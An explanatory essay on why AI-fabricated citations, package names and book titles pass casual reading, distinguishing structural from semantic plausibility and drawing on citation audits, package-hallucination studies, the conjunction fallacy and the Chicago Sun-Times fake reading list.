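# Why Hallucinated Content Looks Right: Structural Plausibility, Semantic Plausibility and the Signs That Give Fabrications Away

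## Hallucinations, fabrications and three ways of reading them

In AI, a hallucination is text from a language model that reads as a statement of fact but is false or has no basis. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, typically a word or part of a word, and adding it to what is already there. They learn to do this during pretraining, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

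Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, likens such a model to a very advanced version of the autocomplete on a phone. The comparison works as a first picture, but it explains hallucination less well than it seems to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. They attribute the errors to fitting a program to the overall distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it then produces words.

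Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) instead define a hallucination as fabricated text with little or no grounding in the training data. They give an example that fits the first definition but may not fit theirs. The old claim that people use 10% of their brains is false, but a model that repeats it may well have seen it in training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also defines hallucination by lack of grounding, but counts the user's input and any retrieved evidence as grounding, along with the training data. The choice of definition rarely matters for an invented paper or court case, because it doesn't exist and the training data will usually contain no trace of it.

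Plausibility is better left out of the definition, though. If a hallucination has to be plausible to count as one, then "people miss hallucinations because they look plausible" is true by stipulation and no experiment could count against it. Besides, some of them are not plausible at all. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list a reference whose authors appear as "Firstname Lastname and Others". It got into a paper accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious conferences in AI research. (GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and bad references, so it has an interest in finding them. Anyone can check its list, however.)

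### Invented things and mistakes about real ones

A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a particular thing, such as a paper, a court case, a quotation or a software package. Many hallucinations, such as errors about a real person, are not fabrications. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

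They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the three searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". Each also gave a year, and every title and year was wrong. These answers are fabrications, or close to it, because each title names a dissertation Kalai never wrote and doesn't help a reader find the one he did write, in 2001. They could also be read as mistakes about the title of that real dissertation.

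That route back is a decent practical test for citations too. Shmatko and colleagues illustrate it with "Deep learning", a famous article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published in *Nature* in 2015. A flawed citation might shorten the first names and print "Deep leaning", but any reader will still find the article. Their hallucinated version gives "Samuel LeCun Jackson" as the author, "Science & Nature" as the journal and 2021 as the year, and it matches nothing that anyone published. Ansari draws the same distinction, noting that a reference with "Smtih" for "Smith" still leads to a real work.

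A fabricated reference sometimes corresponds to a real paper. After GPTZero published its list, one NeurIPS team replied that an error had occurred when they generated a reference, and they supplied the correct one. The two entries share a first author, Mehdi Azabou, and the word "mine" at the start of the title. The remaining authors, the rest of the title and the identifying number all differ. A reader who had only the printed entry could not have worked out which paper the team meant to cite.

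Audits of fabricated references define fabrication differently, which makes their totals hard to compare. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, look only for titles that do not exist. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, also count a real title with a substantially wrong list of authors, but treat a wrong year or venue as ordinary drift. GPTZero's definition is wider still and includes an invented journal or conference, or a first name guessed from an initial. A real title with the wrong authors would therefore count in the last two audits but not in the first.

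### Casual inspection, reflection and lookup

Casual inspection means reading an item in passing, without asking whether it is real and with no outside source to hand. Most people read reference lists this way, because they want to see what the author has drawn on or are on their way to something else. Reflection means stopping to ask whether the item is real, using only the item and what the reader already knows. Lookup means checking the item against an outside record, such as a library index for a paper, a court docket for a case or a package registry for a piece of software.

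We need to explain why fabrications pass casual inspection and what, if anything, exposes them on reflection. A search would settle most cases, but a list of sixty references takes sixty searches, and few readers will do them. Reflection takes seconds, and if it works even moderately well, readers can use it to choose which references to look up. How well reflection works depends heavily on the reader, because a specialist can draw on far more knowledge than a newcomer, while a search gives both the same results.

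Much of the writing on this subject doesn't distinguish reflection from lookup. Shmatko and colleagues say that fabricated citations "look accurate at first glance, but crumble under closer inspection". Their procedure, however, relied entirely on lookup. Software flagged every reference it could not find online, and a person then confirmed the result. This is good evidence that the references are bad, but it doesn't show whether a careful reader could have spotted them without a search engine. Ansari notes that three to five expert peer reviewers read each of the NeurIPS papers, but nobody recorded whether any of them looked closely at the reference list, so their silence can't count as a failure of reflection.

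### Two kinds of plausibility

Fabrications may get past casual inspection because they share two properties with real items. An item has structural plausibility when it follows the format conventions of the kind of item it imitates. It has semantic plausibility when its details fit the subject, each other and the claim they support.

Either property can occur without the other. A reference with authors, title, journal, volume and page range in the right order is structurally plausible even if its title is about medieval beekeeping and the paper citing it is about computer vision. A chatbot's remark that "a Stanford group looked at exactly this around 2021" may suit its subject perfectly but have hardly any format.

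The literature doesn't use these two terms consistently, so a reader who meets them elsewhere should check what they mean there. Ansari uses "semantic plausibility" for invented references whose titles use the vocabulary of their field. He also applies it to journal names that follow the usual pattern, which could just as well be treated as a matter of format. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, report from earlier work that bibliographies written by language models often look "structurally plausible" while being semantically unreliable. They use "structure" to mean the network of citations among the papers in a bibliography, and they measure how densely that network clusters and how far a few papers dominate it. A bibliography could do well on those measures even if its references were badly formatted.

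An example from GPTZero's list appears in the references of Park and Cho's *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (2025), a NeurIPS paper about estimating how uncertain a language model is. The entry lists Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song and Zhilin Zhang as authors. It gives the title "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks", followed by the number arXiv:2107.13586 and the year 2021.

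To a reader skimming the page, this looks like any other entry, with names, a topic, a number and a date in the expected places. ArXiv is the public server where researchers in this field post their papers, often before peer review, and reference lists in AI are full of arXiv numbers. Few-shot learning means getting a model to do a task from a handful of examples, and a transformer is the design behind most current language models, so the title fits in a paper about language models.

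Shmatko and colleagues found no match for the reference's title or authors. It is one of 13 entries on their list from the same paper. How these references got into the paper is unknown, and, as Ansari says of the whole list, it is impossible to tell from the references alone whether they came from fraud, careless use of an AI tool or an honest mistake.

### Why so much of the evidence is about citations

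Invented references are a small part of what language models get wrong, but they dominate the evidence because researchers can check them cheaply. As Zhao and colleagues put it, a cited reference exists or it does not. To count false statements in ordinary prose, someone has to pick out each claim, find evidence on it, and judge the claim against that evidence. People are slow and expensive at this, and if another language model does the judging, its own errors affect the count. Russinovich and colleagues similarly say that technical statements often need an expert to assess them, and call citations "a more auditable surface". They put the cost of one of their scans at about four cents a paper.

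Agrawal and colleagues proposed early on that invented references could be the "model organism" of hallucination research, as the fruit fly is in biology. They asked each of several models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and classed it as hallucinated if the search returned nothing. Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One person's labels matched the Bing results for all 100 titles, and the other three each matched on 99. A test this simple would probably not work on a paragraph of medical advice.

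A check like this makes very large audits possible. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that nearly 147,000 hallucinated citations would enter four large collections of research papers in 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) covered every paper from two years of three language technology conferences and counted the references that match no existing work.

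A program that checks whether a reference exists reports only whether it found a match, and real references can fail to match, so someone still has to check the unmatched ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 5,514 citations in surveys of AI research and found no match for 939. Parsing failures, where the software had garbled the text of a reference, accounted for 78.5% of those, and broken links for another 16.4%. Only 5.1%, fewer than fifty, resembled nothing on record. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, most of the suspicious references also turned out to be variants or ordinary mistakes, and manual checking left 30 fabricated references in 14 papers.

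Zhao and colleagues deal with this by estimating a total instead of judging each reference. They measure the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use, treat it as the background level of human and software error, and attribute the rise above it to hallucination. This method seems sound for a total, but it can't identify which references in a given paper are invented, so it is of limited help to someone who wants to know what an invented reference looks like.

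Even accurate counts leave out a good deal. A citation to a real paper with correct details passes all of these audits even if the paper does not contain the claim attributed to it, and Ansari lists this among the limits of the NeurIPS data. The counts also exclude false statements in running prose. Zhao and colleagues suspect that things are worse outside science, because science has good indexes, strong citation habits and several rounds of review, and most other writing has none of these. This is a reasonable argument rather than a measurement, and one consideration against it is that authors may well read their own sentences more carefully than their reference lists.

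Findings about citations should apply best to other items that have a set format and are listed in a register, such as court cases and software packages. They apply less well to loose factual claims, and those about structural plausibility barely apply at all. A reference has half a dozen fields, such as author, title and page range, and a fabrication can get the form of any of them wrong. The birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai had only a day and a month. Every calendar date is equally well formed, so the format could not have revealed a wrong one.

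## Structural plausibility: keeping to the format

The invented reference in Park and Cho's paper ends with "arXiv:2107.13586" and the year 2021. Someone who knows how arXiv numbers its papers could check that ending without looking it up and find it plausible, even though the cited paper doesn't exist. The digits 2107 stand for July 2021, which matches the year given. The other five digits are a serial number, and arXiv's numbering had passed 13,586 by the end of that July.

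An ending like this can be right or wrong at three levels: syntax (the characters follow the right pattern), range (each value is one that real items take) and agreement (the fields fit together as the numbering rules require). An item is fully structurally plausible when it is right at all three.

### Syntax, range and agreement

Syntax is the easiest level to check, because a short program can do it with no knowledge of the world. An arXiv number from January 2015 or later has four digits, a full stop and five more digits. A DOI (digital object identifier, the code that a publisher registers for an article) has "10.", a number for the publisher, a slash and a suffix that the publisher chooses. A US court citation gives a volume, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports, the page where the case begins, and the year. *Brown v. Board of Education*, for example, is cited as 347 U.S.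 483 (1954).

Checking whether a value is in range requires a little knowledge of the register. "arXiv:2113.04567" has perfect syntax, but it is impossible because the "13" stands for the month. "arXiv:2107.80000" would need 80,000 papers in a month, and arXiv averaged about 15,000 a month in 2021. Some ranges have no strict limit. A journal article of 79 pages is unusual, but a few surveys run that long, so an unusual value is weaker evidence of fabrication than an impossible one.

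Agreement means that fields are consistent with each other. The journal *Scientific Reports* began in 2011 and publishes one volume a year, so volume 13 has to be 2023. A citation to volume 9 in 2023 contains two values that are valid separately but can't both be right. The journal also gives each article a number instead of a page range, so a citation to it shouldn't include "pp. 211–224". Changing the year of *Brown* to 1994 leaves the syntax and range intact but breaks the agreement with volume 347. Parts of a single identifier can also conflict. The "1308" in "arXiv:1308.01234" means August 2013, but the serial number after it has five digits, and arXiv still used four then.

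The agreement meant here follows from how a publisher or register numbers things. Whether an author would write on a particular topic is a question about subject matter, so it belongs to semantic plausibility. The line between structural and semantic plausibility isn't perfectly sharp, but the numbering rules cover most of the useful cases.

None of this means that the item exists. Suppose a small research field has 1,000 active authors, 20 journals and conferences, and a ten-year history. That gives 200,000 combinations of first author, venue and year. If the field has published 10,000 papers, they account for at most 10,000 of those combinations, so a combination picked at random matches no paper at least 95% of the time, even though the author, venue and year are all real. A model that has learned who publishes where should do better than a random pick, but the reference also needs a title,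 and there are far more plausible titles than papers.

### How often an invented number leads to a paper

Some registers, by contrast, leave hardly any gaps between identifiers. Each month, arXiv numbers its papers in sequence. Its astrophysics listing, *Authors and titles for July 2021*, includes serial 14564, so that month's numbers ran at least that far. They probably didn't run much further, since arXiv received 181,630 papers in 2021, an average of 15,136 a month.

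Deleted papers could leave only a few gaps in the sequence, since arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page lists 156 deletions against some 2.98 million submissions up to March 2026. At that rate, a month of 15,000 papers would have about 0.8 deletions. This count would miss serials that arXiv skipped for other reasons, but there would have to be a lot of them to matter. An invented July 2021 serial between 00001 and 14564 therefore leads to a real paper more than 99.9% of the time.

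The chance falls quickly for a model that knows less about the range:

| How someone makes up the number | Chance that it leads to some paper |
|---|---|
| Nine random digits in the right pattern | under 0.3% |
| "2107" and any five digits | about 15% |
| "2107" and a serial up to 20000 | about 75% |
| "2107" and a serial up to 14564 | over 99.9% |

In the top row, fewer than three million of the billion possible numbers belong to papers. Following the syntax alone therefore hardly ever produces a working identifier, but combining it with a good sense of the range almost always does, even without knowledge of any particular paper.

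An invented arXiv number rarely opens the right paper. If a model cites a real paper from July 2021 and guesses its serial number, it has roughly one chance in 15,000 of being correct. The subject will match much more often for a computing reference, because about a third of arXiv's 2021 papers were in computer science. A serial number picked at random from the range will therefore open a computing paper about one time in three. The number 2107.13586 almost certainly opens a real paper, but not the one in the reference, so the entry is probably a case of identifier hijacking.

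With most DOI formats, by contrast, an invented DOI is unlikely to lead to an article. Suppose a publisher has registered 100,000 articles under suffixes of eight lower-case letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion such suffixes, so a random one has about a 1 in 28 million chance of leading to an article. Real suffixes are usually more regular than this, and a model that has picked up a publisher's pattern will hit real articles more often, but most inventions should still lead nowhere.

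Exceptions include conference DOIs that contain a running paper number, such as "10.18653/v1/2023.emnlp-main.398", and the DOIs that arXiv registers for each of its papers, which are based on the arXiv number. An invented DOI of either kind is about as likely to work as an invented arXiv number. Invented court citations are somewhere in between, because a random page in a real volume of law reports will usually fall partway through some other case and only occasionally on its first page.

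The chance that an invented item matches a real one depends on what share of the well-formed possibilities are real. Almost every well-formed arXiv number belongs to a real paper, while very few combinations of author, title, venue and year do. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist can therefore include an arXiv number that leads to a real, different paper.

### Well formed but unverifiable

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models keep to the format when they are short of real references. They wrote 144 research questions across six areas, from medicine to the humanities, and put them to four models with no access to search. Two were commercial models (Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o), and two were smaller models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B). Each model had to write a paragraph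 and a reference list with fixed fields for title, authors, venue, year and DOI.

Each model answered every question under five sets of instructions. The baseline asked for five references. The second added a strict window of publication years, and the third asked for a literature survey with eight references. The fourth told the model not to claim access to its training documents, as some commercial writing assistants do. The last combined all three constraints. In total, the models produced 17,443 references.

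A program then searched for each reference in Crossref, which registers DOIs, and Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. It scored the best match between 0 and 1, with 0.60 of the score for the title, 0.20 for the authors' surnames, 0.15 for the year and 0.05 for the venue. The program labelled a reference as existing at 0.85 or above and as fabricated below 0.60. Anything in between was unresolved. These are the shares that it labelled as existing:

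| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Window of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| All three | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Zhao, Tang and Qian say that the references stayed well formed throughout, but they give no percentage for this. The closest figure they give is the rate at which models broke the date rule, which never exceeded 2.7%. GPT-4o shows the clearest contrast between following the date rule and citing papers that could be confirmed. When the prompt set a range of years, only about one in a thousand of its references fell outside that range, but the program could confirm only 19 in a thousand.

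The remaining 98% can't all be counted as fabrications, because about half of GPT-4o's references under that rule were unresolved. The unresolved group is so mixed because of how references are scored. Suppose an invented reference has the right year and venue for some real paper, a title 70% similar to that paper's and none of its authors. It scores 0.62, just high enough not to be labelled fabricated. When the researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 stayed unresolved. Redistributing the unresolved references in those proportions puts the fabricated share between 33% and 75%, depending on the model and instructions.

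The prompt spelled out the fields, which helped the models with the format, so a looser request for "some sources" may produce less tidy references. Every window of years ended in 2025 and typically spanned five years, so the date rule also asked for recent work, which these models would know least about. The steep drop may have more to do with that than with date rules in general. All four models are also well behind the current ones, so the exact percentages are less likely to carry over than the gap between how many references kept to the format and how many existed.

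Zhao, Tang and Qian read through the failures and found four recurring patterns, though they don't say how common each is. In "venue laundering", a citation pairs a respected journal or conference with a title it never published. "Author bricolage" recombines surnames from the right field into a team that never wrote the paper. In the third pattern, the DOI is invented but has valid syntax, or is left out, sometimes with "n/a" in its place. In "title drift", the title is a near-paraphrase of a real one, so it looks familiar but doesn't match any record.

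Checking syntax and range would catch almost none of this. The "n/a" is easy to see, but it proves little because many genuine references have no DOI. An invented DOI can be detected only by looking it up. In venue laundering, author bricolage and title drift, each field looks right by itself, and the error is in how the fields are combined.

### Package names

Software packages are bundles of reusable code that programmers install by name from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package name has a much simpler format than a citation: it needs little more than permitted characters, and it has no year or volume to get wrong. Invented package names can still look right, so structural plausibility doesn't depend on an elaborate format.

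Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some of the prompts came from popular questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. For the rest, a model turned the description of each of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each language into a coding task. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open-source models recommended did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

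Many of these names recur. According to Socket, a software security company that summarised the work, the researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. 43% of the invented names came back every time and 58% came back more than once. These figures would overstate the repetition across ordinary prompts, because every prompt tested had already produced an invented name. Still, the model can't be choosing at random from all plausible names. An attacker can register packages under the recurring names and fill them with malicious code, a practice known as slopsquatting.

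*Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a user's own computer, lists invented package names such as "sklearn-ai", "pyyamlplus", "groqclient" and "chromastore". The name "pyyamlplus" adds four letters to the real package "pyyaml", and "sklearn-ai" adds three characters to "sklearn", the name programmers use in code for the package scikit-learn. These look like the names of extensions or companion products, which are common among real packages, rather than typing errors, which usually change a letter or two. Counting the letters that differ therefore understates how natural they seem. Spracklen and colleagues also look for names that don't exist in the requested programming language but belong to a real package in another.

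Some apparent inventions come from a mismatch between two sets of names. A Python programmer installs "scikit-image" but writes "skimage" in the code, and installs "Pillow" but writes "PIL". A model that tells someone to install "skimage" has given the name used in code instead of the one used for installation. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, encountered this problem when repeating the experiment on five leading 2026 models. An earlier version of the study listed 127 names as invented by all five, but 26 of those were the correct names to use in code for packages registered under a different name. After rechecking against the live registries, Churilov counts 104 shared inventions and finds that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions are invented.

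The standard library causes a similar problem, because its modules come with the language and don't need an entry in the registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured an average hallucination rate of 32.3% for Python across eight models when it counted these modules as inventions, and 24.7% when it didn't. This makes rates from different studies hard to compare, and the older figures may include some valid names.

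Existence is also a weaker test for packages than for papers, because anyone can register a missing package name at any time, while nobody can upload a paper to an invented arXiv number. Of 179 package recommendations that the software in *Names Can Hurt* flagged as hallucinated, about half had no entry on PyPI. The rest were flagged because their entries looked suspicious. The most frequent of these was "PIL", which is probably a confusion with Pillow rather than an invention. Churilov found at least 23 suggested names that had previously hosted malware, and another that someone registered with malware after he ran his tests.

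### Three hard cases

Typing errors in real citations show that structural plausibility can't establish whether a cited paper exists. If someone drops a digit and prints "arXiv:2107.1358", the syntax is wrong but the paper they meant may well exist. If they swap two digits, the number will usually still pass at every level and lead to a different paper. Swapping two digits in a DOI will more often produce an error message, which at least warns the reader. Typing errors in a title or surname usually break no format rule.

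Software can tolerate such errors by measuring how close a title is to a real one. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, converts the count into a similarity score from 0 to 1, and rejects anything at or below 0.9. "Deep leaning" is missing one letter of the 13-character title "Deep learning", so it scores about 0.92 and passes. A second error would get it rejected, so the rule is strict on short titles. In their data, only 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references generated by models. People still need to check the references that are flagged. The software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million published references, and after about a month of checking by hand, a team of 16 judged 739 of them to be invalid.

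Loose prose raises the opposite difficulty, because almost any wording fits the format. The chatbot's remark about a Stanford group around 2021 is structurally plausible by the definition here, but only trivially. Range still rules out a few things, such as a Stanford group in 1850, before the university existed. It seems best to treat structural plausibility as informative only in proportion to how much the format excludes. The format excludes very little in the Stanford remark, so it can hardly explain why a reader believes it.

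The last case is the reference attributed to "Firstname Lastname and Others" in an accepted NeurIPS paper. Its syntax is fine, since two capitalised words in the author position look like a name, and a program that checked only the pattern would accept it. It fails on range, because "Firstname" and "Lastname" are labels for the parts of a name and hardly anyone is called either. Any reader who glanced at the entry would notice, but it was still published, so a fabrication doesn't need full structural plausibility to get past reviewers, at least when nobody reads the reference list.

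## Semantic plausibility: details that suit the subject

A correctly formatted reference can still look wrong, as one on medieval beekeeping would in a paper on computer vision. Such a reference lacks semantic plausibility, which requires the details to suit the subject, each other and the claim they support.

The invented reference in Park and Cho's paper has a title about few-shot learning, which suits the subject. Its details also suit each other. Dan Hendrycks and Rishi Bommasani are real researchers who work on language models, and 2021 is a natural date because OpenAI's GPT-3 had drawn wide attention to few-shot learning the year before. The reference would look plausible if cited for the claim that models can learn a task from a handful of examples, but not for a claim about how much electricity they use.

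Unlike structural plausibility, semantic plausibility matters as much in free-form prose as in citations. The chatbot's remark about a Stanford group, for example, will seem plausible to anyone who knows that Stanford does a lot of AI research. Some subjects rule out very few details, though. A birthday could fall on any day of the year.

### Truth, probability, coherence and closeness to the truth

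Semantic plausibility differs from truth because true statements can fit their subject badly. For example, the physicist Andre Geim published a paper in 2001 with his hamster as co-author, but a reader would have good reasons to doubt it.

Semantic plausibility also differs from probability, because a very specific detail can fit a subject well and still be unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 105 people whether a weight between 124 and 125 pounds or a weight above 135 pounds was more representative of a female Stanford student, and 68% chose the narrow range, which is close to a typical weight. When they asked a different group which kind of student was more common, 78% chose those above 135 pounds.

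Coherence covers only how the details fit each other. If the beekeeping reference had a medieval historian as its author and a history journal as its venue, it would be coherent but still unsuited to a paper on computer vision.

Semantic plausibility also differs from closeness to the truth. The misprint "Deep leaning" is one letter short of a real title but makes no sense in AI research. The title of Park and Cho's invented reference makes good sense, although no paper has that title.

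### How other fields use the term

Researchers in language technology mostly apply "semantic plausibility" to events. In *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge*, Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018) ask whether a man could swallow a piece of candy, a paintball or a desk. They count the paintball as plausible because it is small enough, even though people hardly ever write about swallowing one. They distinguish plausibility from selectional preference, which is about how typical a thing is in its role, and by that measure candy fits better than a paintball.

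Researchers collected 3,062 events that people had labelled as plausible or implausible, in equal numbers. A program that used only the distribution of words in text classified 68% correctly, and adding human judgements of properties such as size and weight raised this to 76%. *Can a Gorilla Ride a Camel?* (2019) later applied a newer language model to the same task and found that text provides a strong cue to plausibility. A program trained on text can therefore learn something about which events are plausible.

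In this terminology, a good fabrication is usually closer to the candy than to the paintball, because it resembles what people in the field typically write. A paper with a hamster as co-author is closer to the paintball, since it is possible but untypical. The definition in *Plausible-Parrots @ MSP2023* (2024) applies more directly to fabrications. It describes plausible events as likely to happen but not necessarily attested, and an invented paper is often one that somebody could easily have written.

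Psycholinguists use "plausibility" to mean how well the situation in a sentence matches what people know about the world. "The cook chopped the carrots with an axe" is grammatical and easy to understand, but people would rate it as less plausible than the same sentence with a knife. People usually give these ratings on a scale, and *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) likewise treats plausibility as a matter of degree, which seems right for fabrications too.

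### Why detail convinces without making anything more probable

Suppose one colleague says that LeCun has a paper on deep learning. Another says that he has one in *Nature*, from 2015, starting on page 436. The longer statement sounds better informed, but it can't be more probable, because it is true only in situations where the shorter one is true as well. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

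The rule holds because the probability of A and B together is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, and no probability is greater than 1. When B is certain to accompany A, the extra detail leaves the probability unchanged.

Detail can be a reasonable sign that someone knows the subject, since a colleague who gives a page number may well have the paper open. But the rule applies to statements, whoever makes them. Even then, the claim that the paper exists is at least as likely to be true as the claim that it exists and starts on the stated page.

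Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people follow the rule. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the longer statement, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

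The students seem to have judged how well each statement fitted Linda. In a related experiment, 88 students ranked eight statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and 85% of them put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Other students ranked the statements by probability, and their average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks for resemblance. Adding feminism to the bank teller statement made it fit Linda better and seem more probable.

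The main objection is that the students may have understood the question differently. Next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", the plain "bank teller" could suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, choosing the longer statement breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling this out:

- They showed the plain and the longer statement to separate groups, so that nobody could contrast them. The longer one still got a better average rank, 3.3 against 4.4, where 1 is the most probable.
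- They changed the plain statement to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". 57% of 75 students still rated the longer statement as more probable.
- They asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the longer one.

The separate groups answer the objection best, because a reader who sees only "bank teller" has little reason to add "and not a feminist". But the rate fell from 85% to 57% and 56% when the question changed, so the original wording probably explains some of the effect. Asking for counts (how many out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers?) instead of probabilities also reduces the fallacy considerably.

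It may not matter much for fabrications which explanation is right. Even if some students took "probable" to mean something like "in character", they still answered a question about chance by judging fit. A reader who accepts a reference because it looks right for the topic does something similar. This is only an analogy, since nobody in these experiments judged whether a citation was real.

The rule is easy to apply to a citation with five fields. Suppose that a model is describing papers it has seen and gets each field right 90% of the time. The chance that the whole citation is right depends on how the errors are spread:

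| Fields given | Errors all in the same citations | Errors independent | Never two errors in one citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Author, title | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| Author, title, venue | 90% | 73% | 70% |
| Author, title, venue, year | 90% | 66% | 60% |
| All five, with page range | 90% | 59% | 50% |

The values in each column never increase. If the model always got either every field of a citation right or every field wrong, the errors would all fall in the same citations. Real models probably fall between this case and independent errors, since a model trained on thousands of citations of a famous paper will tend to get all its fields right together. If errors were independent, about four in five faulty citations would have only one wrong field, and readers could still trace many of those to the real paper.

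Readers are likely to trust a citation more with each field it includes. When a surname comes with a title, journal, year and page range, the writer seems to have copied the details from the paper itself rather than vaguely remembered a name.

### The summer reading list

Book recommendations have little format beyond a title, an author and a few lines of description. When readers believe a fabricated one, semantic plausibility is therefore a more likely explanation than structural plausibility.

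On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a "Summer reading list for 2025" in a special section called "Heat Index". According to Connecticut Public's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025), only five of the 15 titles were real. These included Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine* and Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*. The other ten entries paired real novelists with books they had never written.

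The invented plots suited the novelists they were attributed to. Isabel Allende, who is known for family sagas with magical elements, was credited with *Tidewater Dreams*. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* quotes the description, in which several generations of a family in a coastal town face rising seas and uncover old secrets. Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, was credited with another science-based thriller, *The Last Algorithm*, about a programmer who discovers that an AI system has become conscious. Percival Everett, who has set several of his real books in the American West, was credited with *The Rainmakers*, set in a near-future West where artificial rain is a luxury.

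These details also suited the claim that the books were worth reading that summer, because each description gave a reason to pick the book up. Allende's *Tidewater Dreams* was described as her first climate fiction novel, which gave fans an explanation if they had never known her to write about the climate. Fans who had never heard of the book could assume it was new.

People who know books brought the list to light. Futurism traces the first image of it to Tina Books, a book podcaster on Instagram, and says that the novelist Rachael King then circulated it on Bluesky. Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes ‘Summer Reading List’ of Fake Books Created With AI* reports that it went viral there on the Tuesday morning, two days after it appeared in print. None of these accounts explains whether anyone recognised the titles as false from memory or searched for them first, so the case doesn't show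 whether reflection would have been enough.

A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, told 404 Media that he had used AI for the list and hadn't checked the results. He said he couldn't believe he had missed it "because it's so obvious". The newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, had bought the section from King Features, which supplies ready-made content to newspapers. In its first statement, reported by Connecticut Public, the owner said that the newsroom had neither created nor approved the list, but that it was "unacceptable" to give readers inaccurate content. King Features fired Buscaglia, according to Fortune (2025).

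Willison (2025) quotes a spokesman for the newspaper's owner as saying that nobody there had reviewed the section, and that they had not usually reviewed such inserts. The list's publication therefore doesn't show that the invented books fooled the editors. Buscaglia's "so obvious" is only weak evidence that the fakes were easy to spot, because he said it after he knew they were fake.

### The urology paper

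The details in the reading list came from what the general public knows about famous novelists. Fabricated details can also suit a very small specialism. In *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers. It describes a 2025 paper on ways of joining the ureters, which carry urine from the kidneys, to a piece of intestine to give urine a new route out of the body.

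According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the audit checked 30 of the paper's references and classed 18 (60%) as fabricated. All 18 suited the paper's narrow surgical topic, named real urologists as authors, and were dated 2023 or 2024.

The audit used an automated system, and about 91% of the references it classed as fabricated really were. At that rate, one or two of the 18 might be real. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes Ella Flemyng, who is in charge of research integrity at the medical research network Cochrane, as saying that the audit lacks "considerable details about the methods". Her criticism is fair, but it affects the exact count more than the main point, because a few errors would still leave the paper with well over a dozen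 invented references that fit its topic closely.

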